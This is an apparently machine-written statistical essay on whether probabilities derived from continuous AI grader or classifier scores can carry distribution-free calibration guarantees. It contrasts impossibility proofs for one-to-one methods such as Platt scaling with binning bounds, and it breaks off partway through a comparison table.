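# Calibration guarantees for probabilities derived from continuous AI evaluation scores

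## From an evaluation score to a stated probability

Probability forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Meteorologists first studied calibration in rain forecasts. The same question now arises in AI evaluation, where a developer, outside tester or regulator wants to know how likely a model's answer is to give someone real help with a dangerous task. Evaluations rarely measure that likelihood directly. They produce a score, and someone has to decide what probability, if any, to assign to it. Statisticians have proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee calibration if its probabilities vary continuously, but methods that output a limited set of values can. Both results depend on how "calibrated" and "guarantee" are defined.

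### Where the scores come from

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade answers against written criteria. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological capabilities, uses such a grader to mark a model's answer to every harmful query it did not refuse. The grader gives up to 25 points on each of four components, including completeness and how far the content goes beyond public sources. Dividing the total by 100 gives a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability.

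Classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1 directly. OpenAI's moderation models, for example, return a score in this range for each of several categories of harmful content, and the documentation describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so a score of 0.8 may mean something different after an upgrade. For this reason, the documentation warns developers whose policies rely on these scores that they may need to recalibrate over time.

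A third kind of score describes a whole model. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, fits an ability level θ to each model and a difficulty b to each question. In the version that Jin and colleagues use for four-choice questions, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right 62.5% of the time. On their chemistry questions GPT-5.5 comes out at +1.21 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at −4.09, which correspond to 79.5% and 44.0% right answers. So this score does come with a probability attached, but it is the probability of picking the right option in an exam.

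Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, say that reading a score between 0 and 1 as a probability is unfounded without strong assumptions. Suppose a grader scores three answers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Squaring the scores gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.81. The order doesn't change, so neither does any measure of how well the grader ranks answers, but the first score, read as a probability, falls from 30% to 9%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general proposition that a strictly increasing rescaling leaves the standard measure of ranking quality unchanged, so good ranking cannot validate the probabilities. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) accordingly treats a grader's marks as ordinal ratings and uses a small labelled set to map them onto a human scale.

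The gap can be large in practice. Jin and colleagues asked three experts to mark fifty harm answers and fifty "defence" dialogues, in which an automated attacker repeatedly tries to get harmful content from the model. The grader's ranking roughly matched the experts', with rank correlations of 0.63 for harm and 0.78 for defence. But its marks ran 18.4 points above theirs on harm, where a high mark means more danger, and 23.8 points above on defence, where a high mark means more safety. Subtracting a constant would not correct this, because the excess varied. On defence it was 17 points for dialogues the grader labelled safe and 40 points for those it labelled unsafe, although only eight were labelled unsafe.

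*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared probabilities with observed frequencies on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. Where the grader's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to possible next words) gave the first response an average chance of 0.31 of being better, it was better 57% of the time. Asking the grader to state a probability gave a closer match. Where the stated probabilities averaged 0.29, the first response was better 41% of the time. These results concern preferences between chat responses, which are quite different from dangerous capabilities. The percentages are also rough, because the 490 pairs are spread over five bands, but the gap between 0.31 and 57% is still large.

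### A thousand graded answers

One invented example illustrates all the methods. An evaluator asks a model questions from a dangerous-capability test and collects 1,000 answers. A grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. A panel of experts then reads every answer and judges that 200 of them would be materially useful for the dangerous task. X is everything there is to know about an item (the question and the full text of the answer), f(X) is its score, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the panel finds the answer useful and 0 otherwise. The evaluator wants a probability that Y = 1 for answer 1,001, which the grader has scored but the panel has not read.

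The outcome Y here is the panel's verdict, and experts differ. One of the three experts in Jin and colleagues' study consistently gave lower marks than the other two, so the definition of Y includes the rule for combining votes. A useful answer is also not the same as actual harm. Jin and colleagues make a similar reservation about their expected-harm figure, which they measure in marking points per query, "not in a calibrated probability of real-world harm".

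The 1,000 labelled answers form the calibration set, a set of items that have both a score and a label and are kept separate from the grader's training data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to estimate how often a grader accepts answers that people call correct and how often it rejects answers that people call incorrect. Here, a calibration method takes the score function f and the calibration set and returns a function h that assigns a probability to every future item.

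All the guarantees discussed here assume that the 1,000 labelled answers and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution. Evaluators can break this assumption without noticing. If the 1,000 answers respond to twenty rewordings of each of fifty questions, they carry less information than 1,000 independent answers, perhaps not much more than fifty. A new model version or topic changes the distribution itself. Afrin and Shihab stress that a grader is calibrated only for a particular distribution, and they prove that labels from an old task plus unlabelled items from a new one cannot guarantee calibration on the new one. For example, two new tests could have identical answers and scores, but the panel would find 25% of the answers useful in one and 75% in the other, whatever the score. A method without the new labels cannot tell the two tests apart, so any single probability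 it states is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### The definition of calibration

A function f with values between 0 and 1 is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average outcome among items with the same stated probability. Since Y is either 0 or 1, that average is the share of useful answers. The definition applies to both a raw score and the output h of a calibration method.

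Gupta and colleagues show that a function meets the definition exactly when it sorts items into groups by some rule and states, for every item, the true frequency in its group. The groups can range from single items to one group containing everything. With one group, the evaluator states 20% for every answer, from the most detailed to a flat refusal. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use this predictor to show that calibration does not make a forecast informative. A second predictor might state 5% for 800 of the answers and 80% for the other 200. If these are the true frequencies, there are again 200 useful answers in all (40 plus 160), and both predictors are perfectly calibrated. But the average squared difference between probability and outcome is 0.16 for the first and 0.07 for the second, and only the second helps anyone decide which answers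 to worry about.

Even the overall average is not known exactly. If the true rate is 20%, a sample of 1,000 will usually give something within about 2.5 points of it. Gupta and colleagues therefore work with a weaker requirement. A predictor is approximately calibrated, with margin ε and failure probability α, if

|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of receiving a stated probability within five percentage points of the true frequency among answers given that same probability. When a method learns its probabilities from a calibration set, the 90% accounts for randomness in both the calibration set and the new answer. Every predictor meets the requirement if either ε or α is 1, so a claim of approximate calibration is uninformative unless it gives both numbers and both are small.

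A calibration guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every possible distribution of scores and outcomes, given independent draws. Platt scaling, which turns scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve, may work very well when the true relation is close to logistic. A distribution-free guarantee cannot depend on the relation having that shape.

For measuring miscalibration after the fact, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE),

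ECE = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ],

the average gap between the stated probability and the true frequency at that stated value. Suppose the predictor above had stated 10% for the 800 answers (true frequency 5%) and 60% for the 200 (true frequency 80%). Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Eight points sounds tolerable, but it averages a small overstatement on the harmless answers with a 20-point understatement on exactly those an evaluator cares about.

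ECE and approximate calibration constrain each other. A fixed predictor that meets the requirement with ε and α has an ECE of at most ε + α, because the gap is at most ε for all but a fraction α of items and at most 1 for the rest. Conversely, an ECE of 0.01 means at most a tenth of items have a gap above 0.10.

Both definitions refer to the frequency at a stated value, which is a problem for continuous scores. A score is continuous (technically, nonatomic) if no value recurs with positive probability. Among 1,000 such scores no two are equal, so each stated value applies to only one answer and has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. Histogram binning creates repeated values by grouping scores into intervals and reporting each group's observed frequency. Some graders repeat values even without binning. Landesberg's main grader could return any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only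 about twenty. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often values repeat.

### What a 30% for answer 1,001 does and does not state

Suppose a calibrated method states 0.30 for answer 1,001. In the long run, 30% of the answers that receive this number are useful. The stated number can be far from E[Y | X], the probability that this particular answer is useful given everything about it. Imagine 100 answers at 0.30, half on one topic with 27 useful and half on another with 3 useful. Somebody who takes the topic into account would say 54% for an answer on the first topic and 6% for one on the second, and 30% would still be correct for the hundred together. Gopalan and Hu give an example with rain, in which one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance for a day to which another gives 30%. The forecasters do not contradict each other, because they average over different groups of days.

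Knowing E[Y | X] would be better, but it is hard to estimate because no two answers are quite alike and the evaluator sees only one verdict for each. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that, when features are continuous and labels are noisy, distribution-free intervals for E[Y | X] stay wide however much data there is.

A prediction set provides another kind of guarantee. It lists possible outcomes, here "useful", "not useful" or both, and contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents a distribution-free method, meaning that the guarantee holds for independent draws from any distribution, even if the sample is small and the underlying model is poor. But the set may give the evaluator very little information. If 30% of a group of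 answers are useful, the set "not useful" would be wrong three times in ten, so a method aiming at 90% will often have to return both outcomes. Gupta and colleagues note that if every answer is useful with probability one half, a 90% prediction set must return both outcomes for at least 80% of items, even with unlimited data. Barber concludes that when labels are noisy, one should estimate the probability rather than try to predict the label.

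### From an answer to a model

So far every probability has been about an answer, but people who set policy for a model usually want one about the model, such as the chance that it crosses a capability threshold. A calibrated grader does not provide this probability. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out an intermediate step for ordinary questions. Because a language model samples its answers, it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The paper separates the probability that one given response is correct from the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct responses over unlimited repeats. In its experiments, questions on which a single sampled response was wrong had expected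 accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. The difference matters for misuse because a determined user can ask again. Suppose 30% of answers in the example's test are useful. A stated probability of 30% per answer is then calibrated, but the chance of getting a useful answer in ten tries depends on how the useful answers are spread across questions. If every question yields a useful answer 30% of the time, ten independent tries produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. If instead three questions in ten always yield one and the rest never do, the probability after ten tries is still 30%.

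There are far fewer labelled cases for models than for individual answers. The 1,000 answers provide 1,000 labelled cases for the question "is this answer useful?" but at most one for "has this model crossed the threshold?". Jin and colleagues evaluate twelve commercial models, a fair number for such work, but warn that this gives limited statistical power. The models also come from only four families and include successive releases of the same line, so they poorly approximate independent draws. The study deliberately does not measure realised harm, so it provides no labels for that outcome either.

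Suppose twelve independent models were each given a 30% chance of crossing a threshold, and someone later established which had crossed. If the 30% were exactly right, there would be about a 98% chance that between one and seven had crossed. Five crossings would be unremarkable whether the true rate were 30% or 50%.

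## Proofs that continuous probabilities cannot carry the guarantee

A single distribution on which a method fails is enough to refute a distribution-free guarantee for that method. It is harder to show that every method with continuous output fails on some distribution. The proofs all do this with a pair of distributions that produce practically identical calibration sets but have very different true frequencies at individual scores.

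### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a grader's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all answers are useful (rather than a fifth, as in the earlier example, to simplify the arithmetic). In a "smooth world", an answer with score s is useful with probability s. An evaluator who reports the score as the probability is perfectly calibrated there, so the ECE is 0.

In the striped world, the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into a billion cells of equal width, each with a permanent label. Every answer in a cell labelled 1 is useful, and no answer in a cell labelled 0 is. A biased coin flip determined each label, and a cell at s got a 1 with probability s, so about 30% of the cells near 0.3 have the label 1. The range from 0.29 to 0.31 contains twenty million cells, so about 30% of the answers across that whole range are useful, as in the other world.

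At a single score the worlds have nothing in common. The true frequency at 0.3 is 30% in the smooth world and either 0% or 100% in the striped one. Reporting s as the probability is wrong by 1 − s in the cells labelled 1, which make up a share s of the cells nearby, and wrong by s in the others. The average gap near s is

s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s),

and the average of this over the whole scale is

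ECE = ∫₀¹ 2s(1 − s) ds = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

For 64% of answers, the stated probability is more than 20 points away from the true frequency at that value.

Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 labelled answers. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a cell, so the probability that any cell contains two of the answers is at most 0.0005. If no cell does, each answer's label is a separate coin flip that lands on "useful" with probability s, just as in the smooth world (apart from a discrepancy of less than the width of a cell). No statistical test can distinguish two worlds whose samples have the same distribution. Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because there is always another striped world with narrower cells.

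This rules out a guarantee. Suppose a calibration method guarantees, for every distribution, an ECE of at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.99, and sometimes returns a strictly increasing curve, which gives every score its own probability. In the striped world, the method's sample reveals the labels of at most 1,000 cells out of a billion. If the curve assigns probability p to cells near s, the average gap there is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, which is at least the smaller of s and 1 − s. Averaged over the scale, that is at least 1/4. Any such curve therefore exceeds the 0.01 limit in the striped world, so the method can return one there at most 1% of the time. Since the samples are practically the same in the smooth world, the method can return one at most about 1.05% of the time there too, even though reporting the score itself would have been perfect.

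Something like the striped world arises easily. Suppose the expert panel would always give the same verdict on the same text, and no two texts get the same score. Then the true frequency at every score is 0% or 100%. The earlier predictor, which assigns 5% to 800 answers and 80% to the other 200, is perfectly calibrated. If someone changes its forecasts from the ninth decimal place onward so that every text has its own number, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.14, though nobody using the forecasts would notice the change.

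### How long a distribution-free interval must be

Barber studies distribution-free intervals for E[Y | X], the probability for one particular item. A procedure uses the calibration set to compute an interval for each new item, and the interval must contain E[Y | X] with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution. Barber proves that if the features are continuous, the interval must also contain the outcome Y itself with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the calibration set cannot rule out that every item has a permanent label, in which case E[Y | X] would equal that label. Barber notes that a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues already contains the construction behind the proof.

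A more general lemma in the same paper replaces the permanent labels with hidden probabilities. Suppose each item had its own hidden probability Z, and the Z's of similar items averaged to the E[Y | X] the evaluator believes in. The data would look the same again, so the interval must contain Z with probability at least 1 − α.

From this lemma one can compute how long the intervals must be. Let every answer be useful with probability one half, whatever its text, and let α = 0.1. Write g(z) for the chance that the interval for a new answer contains the number z. Now let the hidden probabilities be 0.5 − u for half of the items and 0.5 + u for the rest, so that they average 0.5. The lemma gives

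½ g(0.5 − u) + ½ g(0.5 + u) ≥ 0.9.

This is true for every u between 0 and 0.5, so the average of g over the whole scale is at least 0.9. The average of g is also the expected length of the interval, so an interval for a quantity that is exactly 0.5 for every item must have an expected length of at least 0.9.

If the constant probability is t instead of one half, with t between α and ½, the minimum is 1 − α/(2t). For answers that are useful 20% of the time, this gives 0.75. The minimum is also 0.75 if the probability varies from answer to answer but stays between 20% and 80%. Only rare outcomes allow short intervals, and even at a constant 5% the minimum is 0.25, five times the probability itself.

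These formulas do not depend on the sample size. The bound also holds for every continuous distribution, so no procedure can give short intervals in easy cases and long ones in hard cases. Barber constructs a procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length whenever the probabilities can be estimated well, so there is little room to improve the bound.

### From intervals to calibration

Calibration requires less than this because it concerns only E[Y | f(X)], the frequency among all answers with the same score. Gupta and colleagues show that a continuous score still keeps too much of the detail that causes the problem, though a score could in principle discard it. They use a confidence interval "with respect to f", which depends on the item only through its score and has to contain E[Y | f(X)] with probability at least 1 − α.

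Their Theorem 1 shows that if a predictor f is approximately calibrated with margin ε and failure probability α, then the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε is a confidence interval with respect to f. This only rearranges the definition. For example, a stated probability of 30% with a margin of five points gives the interval from 25% to 35%.

The theorem also includes a converse, that the midpoints of such intervals form an approximately calibrated predictor whose margin is half the largest width, but this is not quite right as stated. Suppose ten scores are equally common and all get the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, while the true frequency is 60% at nine of them and 100% at the tenth. The intervals are correct for 90% of items. But the midpoint predictor assigns 50% to every item while the overall frequency is 64%, so the 14-point gap exceeds the 10-point margin for every item. The converse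 holds if different scores have different midpoints, or if all the intervals are correct at once. The impossibility proof requires only the other direction.

Theorem 2 extends Barber's first result to scores. If an interval with respect to f is valid for every distribution, then it must contain the outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α whenever the scores are continuous. The proof starts by drawing a very long list of labeled items from the true distribution P and defining a new distribution Q that picks entries from this fixed list at random. Because the scores are continuous, no two entries have the same score, so under Q the score identifies the entry and its label, and E[Y | f(X)] equals Y. The interval is valid for every distribution, including Q, so under Q it contains Y with probability at least 1 − α. A random selection of 1,001 entries from a list of a billion will almost never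 include the same entry twice, and 1,001 different entries of a random list are equivalent to 1,001 independent draws from P. As the list grows, the difference between Q and P disappears for a sample of this size, so the interval must also contain Y with probability at least 1 − α under P.

Corollary 1 turns this into a width. Let Y be a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with the score, so that the true frequency is 0.5 at every score. The interval contains 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and it contains Y with probability at least 1 − α, so it contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. Because Y is either 0 or 1, an interval that contains both is at least 0.5 wide. The expected width is then at least

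0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α,

which is 0.4 for α = 0.1, at any sample size.

Theorem 3 applies this to calibration methods that convert scores into probabilities by a one-to-one function, meaning that different scores always get different probabilities. The output h(X) of such a method identifies the score f(X), so E[Y | h(X)] = E[Y | f(X)]. If the method were approximately calibrated with margin ε under every distribution, the interval from h(X) − ε to h(X) + ε would be a distribution-free interval with respect to f. For a 90% guarantee, the interval's width, 2ε, must be at least 0.4 by Corollary 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 however large the calibration set is. Gupta and colleagues call a method asymptotically calibrated if, for some α below 0.5, its guaranteed margin shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows, and no one-to-one method meets this definition.

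The true minimum for ε is 0.5, which is even worse than 0.2. An interval of fixed width 2ε can contain both 0 and 1 only if 2ε is at least 1. A narrower interval contains the result of a fair coin flip at most half the time, but Theorem 2 requires 90%. A margin of 0.5 is worthless because a predictor that states 50% for every answer achieves it under any distribution.

### Why Platt and temperature scaling fail

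Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the calibration set and reports

h(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a f(X) + b))).

Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, fits only one number, T. It divides the log-odds of the network's probability by T and converts the result back into a probability. Under the usual constraints (a and T are positive), both curves are strictly increasing, so two answers with different scores always get different probabilities. Theorem 3 therefore applies to both, and to beta calibration, a more flexible relative. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every method that fits a fixed number of parameters and has continuous output.

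A second, more ordinary reason these methods can fail is that the curve may have the wrong shape. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example with only four possible scores in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In a separate, invented case, the scores 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 are equally common, with true frequencies of 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%. With unlimited data, Platt scaling gives about 4.5%, 26.5%, 73.5% and 95.5%. Its two parameters can't match all four frequencies, so the ECE stays at 0.11. Temperature scaling is even more rigid. It leaves a probability of 50% unchanged for every T, so it can't correct that probability if the answers at that score are useful 30% of the time.

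A large enough calibration set reveals a wrong shape when there are only four possible scores, because each score recurs hundreds of times in 1,000 answers and the evaluator can compare the stated probability with the observed frequency. With continuous scores, the evaluator can't make this comparison at a single score, so a Platt curve that looks perfect on the calibration set could come from either the smooth or the striped world.

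### Between discrete and continuous

Corollary 1 covers only scores that can have a continuous distribution. A score with five possible values causes no difficulty, because each value soon has plenty of labels. Lee and Barber analyze the cases between these extremes in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021). They measure how close a distribution is to continuous by its effective support size M, the smallest number of distinct values that account for all but a small share γ of the items. Their theorem concerns intervals for E[Y | X], but we can apply it to calibration if we treat the score as the only feature.

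The theorem states that the expected length of a distribution-free interval is at least

⅓ σ² (γ − α − β)^1.5 × min(M^¼ / n^½, 1),

where n is the number of labelled items and σ² is a level that the variance of the outcome reaches for at least a share 1 − β of items. The last factor contains the main finding. If M is much larger than n², the factor is 1 and the intervals cannot shrink, just as with continuous features. If M is much smaller than n², the factor goes to zero as n grows. With 1,000 labels it is 0.1 for 100 distinct values, 0.32 for 10,000 and 1 for a million.

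These are rates, not the widths an evaluator would get. For fair coin flips with continuous features and α = 0.1, the whole expression is at most 0.07, while Barber's bound is 0.9. The theorem's constants are so loose that it is useful only for locating the boundary.

The boundary lies at n² because only pairs of answers with the same score are informative. If the panel accepts one answer in a pair and rejects the other, that score cannot have a permanent label. With 1,000 labels spread evenly over M values, the expected number of such pairs is 499,500/M. This is about 50 for M = 10,000, enough to help distinguish the smooth world from the striped one, but only 0.0005 for M = 1 billion.

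Lee and Barber also construct a procedure that uses these repeated values. It starts from a guess at the true frequencies, which could come from logistic regression or a neural network trained on other data. For every value that occurs at least twice, it computes the squared difference between the average outcome and the guess, then subtracts the part that chance alone would explain. The sum of these results is used to estimate the guess's overall error and set the width of the intervals. A bad guess makes the intervals wide, but they remain valid. The procedure can work even if M is larger than n, when most new items have a value that never occurred in the calibration set. The error estimated from the repeated values applies to the others, on average, because which values repeat is random.

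Unlabelled data doesn't get around the boundary, because the proof of the lower bound relies only on ignorance about outcomes at given scores. Grading costs much less than expert panels, so an evaluator could have the grader score ten million more answers and learn the distribution of scores almost exactly, but the bound would be the same even if that distribution were known perfectly. Restricting the problem to yes-or-no outcomes doesn't make it easier either, because a valid method for them could also handle outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator would only need to replace each outcome with a coin flip that comes up yes with probability equal to that outcome.

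### A limit of about n² distinct values

The n² boundary applies to calibration as well. Rossellini and colleagues prove this for any procedure that takes n labelled items and returns a predictor. The procedure may train a network from scratch, recalibrate an existing score or do both, and its output need not be a one-to-one function of anything. Suppose that it guarantees, for every distribution, an ECE of at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Then their Theorem 4.1 states that, for every distribution, the probability that some n² values cover at least a share 1 − γ of the predictor's outputs is at least

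1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ²_γ,

where e is 2.718. The quantity σ²_γ, the effective variance, measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. To compute it, one looks for the set of items that contributes least to the average variance of Y given X, among all sets containing at least a share γ of the items, and takes that set's contribution. If the outcomes are nearly certain given the features, the effective variance is close to zero and the theorem has no force.

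The proof again uses a fixed list, this time with n² entries. The procedure learns from n random picks from the list, and its guarantee must hold when data are drawn at random from it. If the predictor gives each remaining entry a different probability, the true frequency at each of these probabilities is that entry's label. The ECE is then the average distance between the label and the stated probability, which is at least the variance of the outcome. The ECE can therefore be low only if outputs repeat. With n² entries, n random picks are all different more than half the time, which accounts for the factor 2 in the formula.

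Whether the theorem has any bite depends on the numbers. With an effective variance of 0.1 it gives the following.

| ECE bound and failure rate (each) | Labels n | n² | Minimum probability that n² values suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 million | none (the formula gives −0.14) |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million | none (−0.09) |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.89 |

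At 0.01 the theorem is vacuous for every sample size, because 2e × 0.02/0.1 exceeds 1. Even the 0.89 in the last row is a weaker result than it seems. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ¼, so the effective variance is at most γ/4, and a value of 0.1 requires γ to be at least 0.4. At γ = 0.4, the hundred million values cover at least 60% of the outputs, and the theorem does not restrict the rest. Covering 90% requires γ = 0.1, which limits the effective variance to 0.025 and lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.54. If 20% of answers are useful and nothing in the text helps to predict which, the variance is 0.16, and an effective variance of 0.1 corresponds to covering only 37.5% of outputs.

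For an evaluator with 1,000 labels and a target of 0.01, the argument from the smooth and striped worlds still rules out a continuous guarantee, because it limits strictly increasing curves to about 1% of samples in the smooth world. Theorem 4.1 is weaker in this case because it has to work for every kind of predictor and every distribution, and because it counts values only up to n². However, it also applies to discrete outputs that are very finely divided.

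### Numbers in a computer

Computers store scores as numbers from a finite set, so values recur with positive probability and the theorems for continuous scores do not strictly apply. The n² limit resolves this objection because the relevant comparison is between the number of possible values and the square of the number of labels. Simple counting gives the number of values between 0 and 1 in the standard floating-point formats.

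| Format of the score | Distinct values from 0 to 1 | Labels needed for n² to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 2.1 billion |
| 32-bit | 1.07 billion | about 32,600 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 15,361 | 124 |
| Two decimal places | 101 | 11 |

With 1,000 labels, n² is a million, so scores in 64-bit or 32-bit format are effectively continuous. The objection is correct for 16-bit scores and scores with two decimal places, which are not effectively continuous.

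The raw count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because floating-point numbers crowd together near zero, where few scores may fall. Only 8.4 million of the 32-bit values lie between 0.5 and 1, and about 29 million values are enough to cover 90% of evenly spread scores. That is still far more than the n² limit of one million for an evaluator with 1,000 labels, so the limit still excludes a guarantee. With 10,000 labels, n² rises to 100 million, and the limit neither excludes nor establishes a guarantee for evenly spread 32-bit scores.

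In the striped world, rounding the score to two decimal places lowers the ECE from 1/3 to almost zero. Most of the stated values then cover about ten million cells each, and the share of cells labelled 1 at each value is close to the value itself. Rounding alone does not correct a grader whose scores are systematically too high, but it makes values recur, about ten times each for 1,000 evenly spread answers, so the calibration set begins to contain evidence of the error.

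### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that every method of a certain kind fails its guarantee on some distribution, which may not be the evaluator's. They don't show that any given continuous predictor is miscalibrated. The raw score in the smooth world, for example, is continuous and perfectly calibrated. A Platt-scaled 30% for answer 1,001 may well be within a percentage point of the true frequency, but the evaluator cannot prove this from the labels alone. For the same reason, no one can certify without assumptions that a fixed continuous predictor has low ECE.

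Guarantees are possible again under added assumptions. If the true relation between score and frequency is logistic, Platt scaling has only two unknown numbers to estimate, and the error shrinks roughly like 1/√n. A weaker assumption is that the frequency changes by no more than a known multiple of the change in the score. Lee and Barber cite the classical result that intervals for a single feature can then shrink like n^(−1/3). Up to a constant factor, that is 0.1 for 1,000 labels and about 0.05 for 10,000. This assumption rules out the striped world, where the frequency jumps between 0% and 100% from one cell to the next.

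The degree of smoothness has to come from outside the data. Statisticians have known for decades that a procedure generally can't use the sample to estimate how smooth a function is and safely shorten its intervals to match. Barber reviews the special conditions under which it can, but there are no such exceptions in the distribution-free setting.

For graded answers, the assumption can be literally false but still sensible. If the panel is consistent and every text has a different score, the frequency at any exact score is 0% or 100%. An evaluator who draws a smooth curve through the labels treats the later decimal places of the score as noise and estimates the frequency among answers with similar scores. Decision-makers usually want to know that frequency, but the definition of calibration uses the frequency at the exact score.

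## Proofs of what a limited set of output values allows

Histogram binning assigns the same probability to all answers whose scores fall in the same interval (a bin). The frequency among answers with similar scores is therefore also the frequency among answers given that probability, so the impossibility theorems for one-to-one methods do not apply to histogram binning.

### From scores to bins

The simplest version uses bins of fixed width. Before looking at any data, the evaluator cuts the scale at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The evaluator then sorts the 1,000 labelled answers into the five bins and computes the share of useful answers in each. Answer 1,001 receives the share for the bin that contains its score.

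Scores are rarely spread evenly, though. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 answers score below 0.2 and only 20 score 0.8 or more. If the panel found 16 of those 20 useful, every future answer in the top bin gets a probability of 80% based on only 20 labels. A bin without any labelled answers has no rate to report.

Equal-count bins avoid this problem. The evaluator ranks the answers by score, cuts the ranking into five groups of 200, and uses the scores at the cuts as the bin edges. Suppose the panel found 0, 10, 20, 50 and 120 useful answers in the five groups, from the lowest scores to the highest. The stated probabilities are then 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. But the top bin always holds a fifth of all answers, so the 20 answers that scored 0.8 or more, 16 of them useful, get the same stated 60% as the other 180.

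Neither version needs a good grader. If the scores were random numbers, the method would assign every answer a probability of about 20%, which is calibrated but uninformative.

### The margin for each bin

Every bin b has a true rate π_b, which the evaluator would see with unlimited labels, and an observed rate π̂_b. Theorem 4 of Gupta and colleagues limits the distance between them in all B bins at once. With probability at least 1 − α,

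|π_b − π̂_b| ≤ √(2 V̂_b ln(3B/α) / N_b) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N_b for every bin b,

where N_b is the number of labelled answers in the bin and V̂_b is the variance of their outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes V̂_b is simply π̂_b(1 − π̂_b).

The middle bin has 20 useful answers out of 200, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With five bins and α = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(150) = 5.01, and the two terms are 0.067 and 0.075. The margin is therefore about ±0.14, and the true rate could be from 0% to 24%. With 2,000 labelled answers in the bin and the same observed rate, the terms drop to 0.021 and 0.008, for a margin of about ±0.03. Ten times as many labels make the margin about five times smaller, because the first term is proportional to 1/√N_b and the second to 1/N_b.

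Covering all five bins at once widens the margin only slightly. For a single bin, the logarithm would be ln(30) = 3.40 and the margin would be 0.11 instead of 0.14.

Corollary 3 uses these margins to show that the binned predictor is approximately calibrated, with failure probability α and a margin ε calculated by applying the formula above to the bin with the fewest labels. The flawed converse in Theorem 1 does not affect this guarantee, because Theorem 4 covers all bins simultaneously. However, the proof requires the widest margin of any bin, and that may not be the margin of the bin with the fewest labels, because variance matters as well as the count. If the bottom bin had 199 answers, none of them useful, its margin would be 0.076, while the top bin, at 60%, has a margin of 0.18. It is safest to use the widest margin, which here gives ε = 0.18.

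That margin is poor, but with a fixed number of bins it goes to zero for every distribution as the calibration set grows, which no one-to-one method can guarantee.

### Exact limits for counts

The bottom bin has no useful answers among 200. Its observed variance is zero, so only the second term of Theorem 4 remains, 3 × 5.01 / 200 = 0.075. The evaluator can do much better with a direct calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of 200 answers is useful is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Sharing α = 0.1 equally over five bins leaves 0.02 for each, and solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.02 gives

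p = 1 − 0.02^(1/200) = 0.019.

If the true rate were above 1.9%, a sample without a single useful answer would occur less than 2% of the time.

Both limits are a constant divided by 200, but the constant is 15.0 for the theorem and 3.9 for the direct calculation. Theorem 4 uses an inequality for averages of any bounded quantity, which could be a mark between 0 and 1 as well as a yes-or-no verdict. It estimates the variance from the same sample, and the second term allows for the possibility that the true variance is positive even when the observed variance is zero. The direct calculation doesn't need this term, because the distribution of a count of yes-or-no outcomes depends only on p. The direct calculation also bounds the true rate only from above, whereas the theorem bounds it on both sides. This explains little of the difference, since an exact two-sided limit is still only 0.023.

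The Clopper–Pearson interval, or exact binomial interval, is a standard formula for counts other than zero. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of police reports on road crashes, uses it for observed frequencies. The table compares the exact interval with Theorem 4 for the five bins. Each exact interval has a confidence level of 98%, so all five are correct together at least 90% of the time.

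| Useful answers out of 200 | Stated probability | Range from Theorem 4 | Exact binomial range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0–2% |
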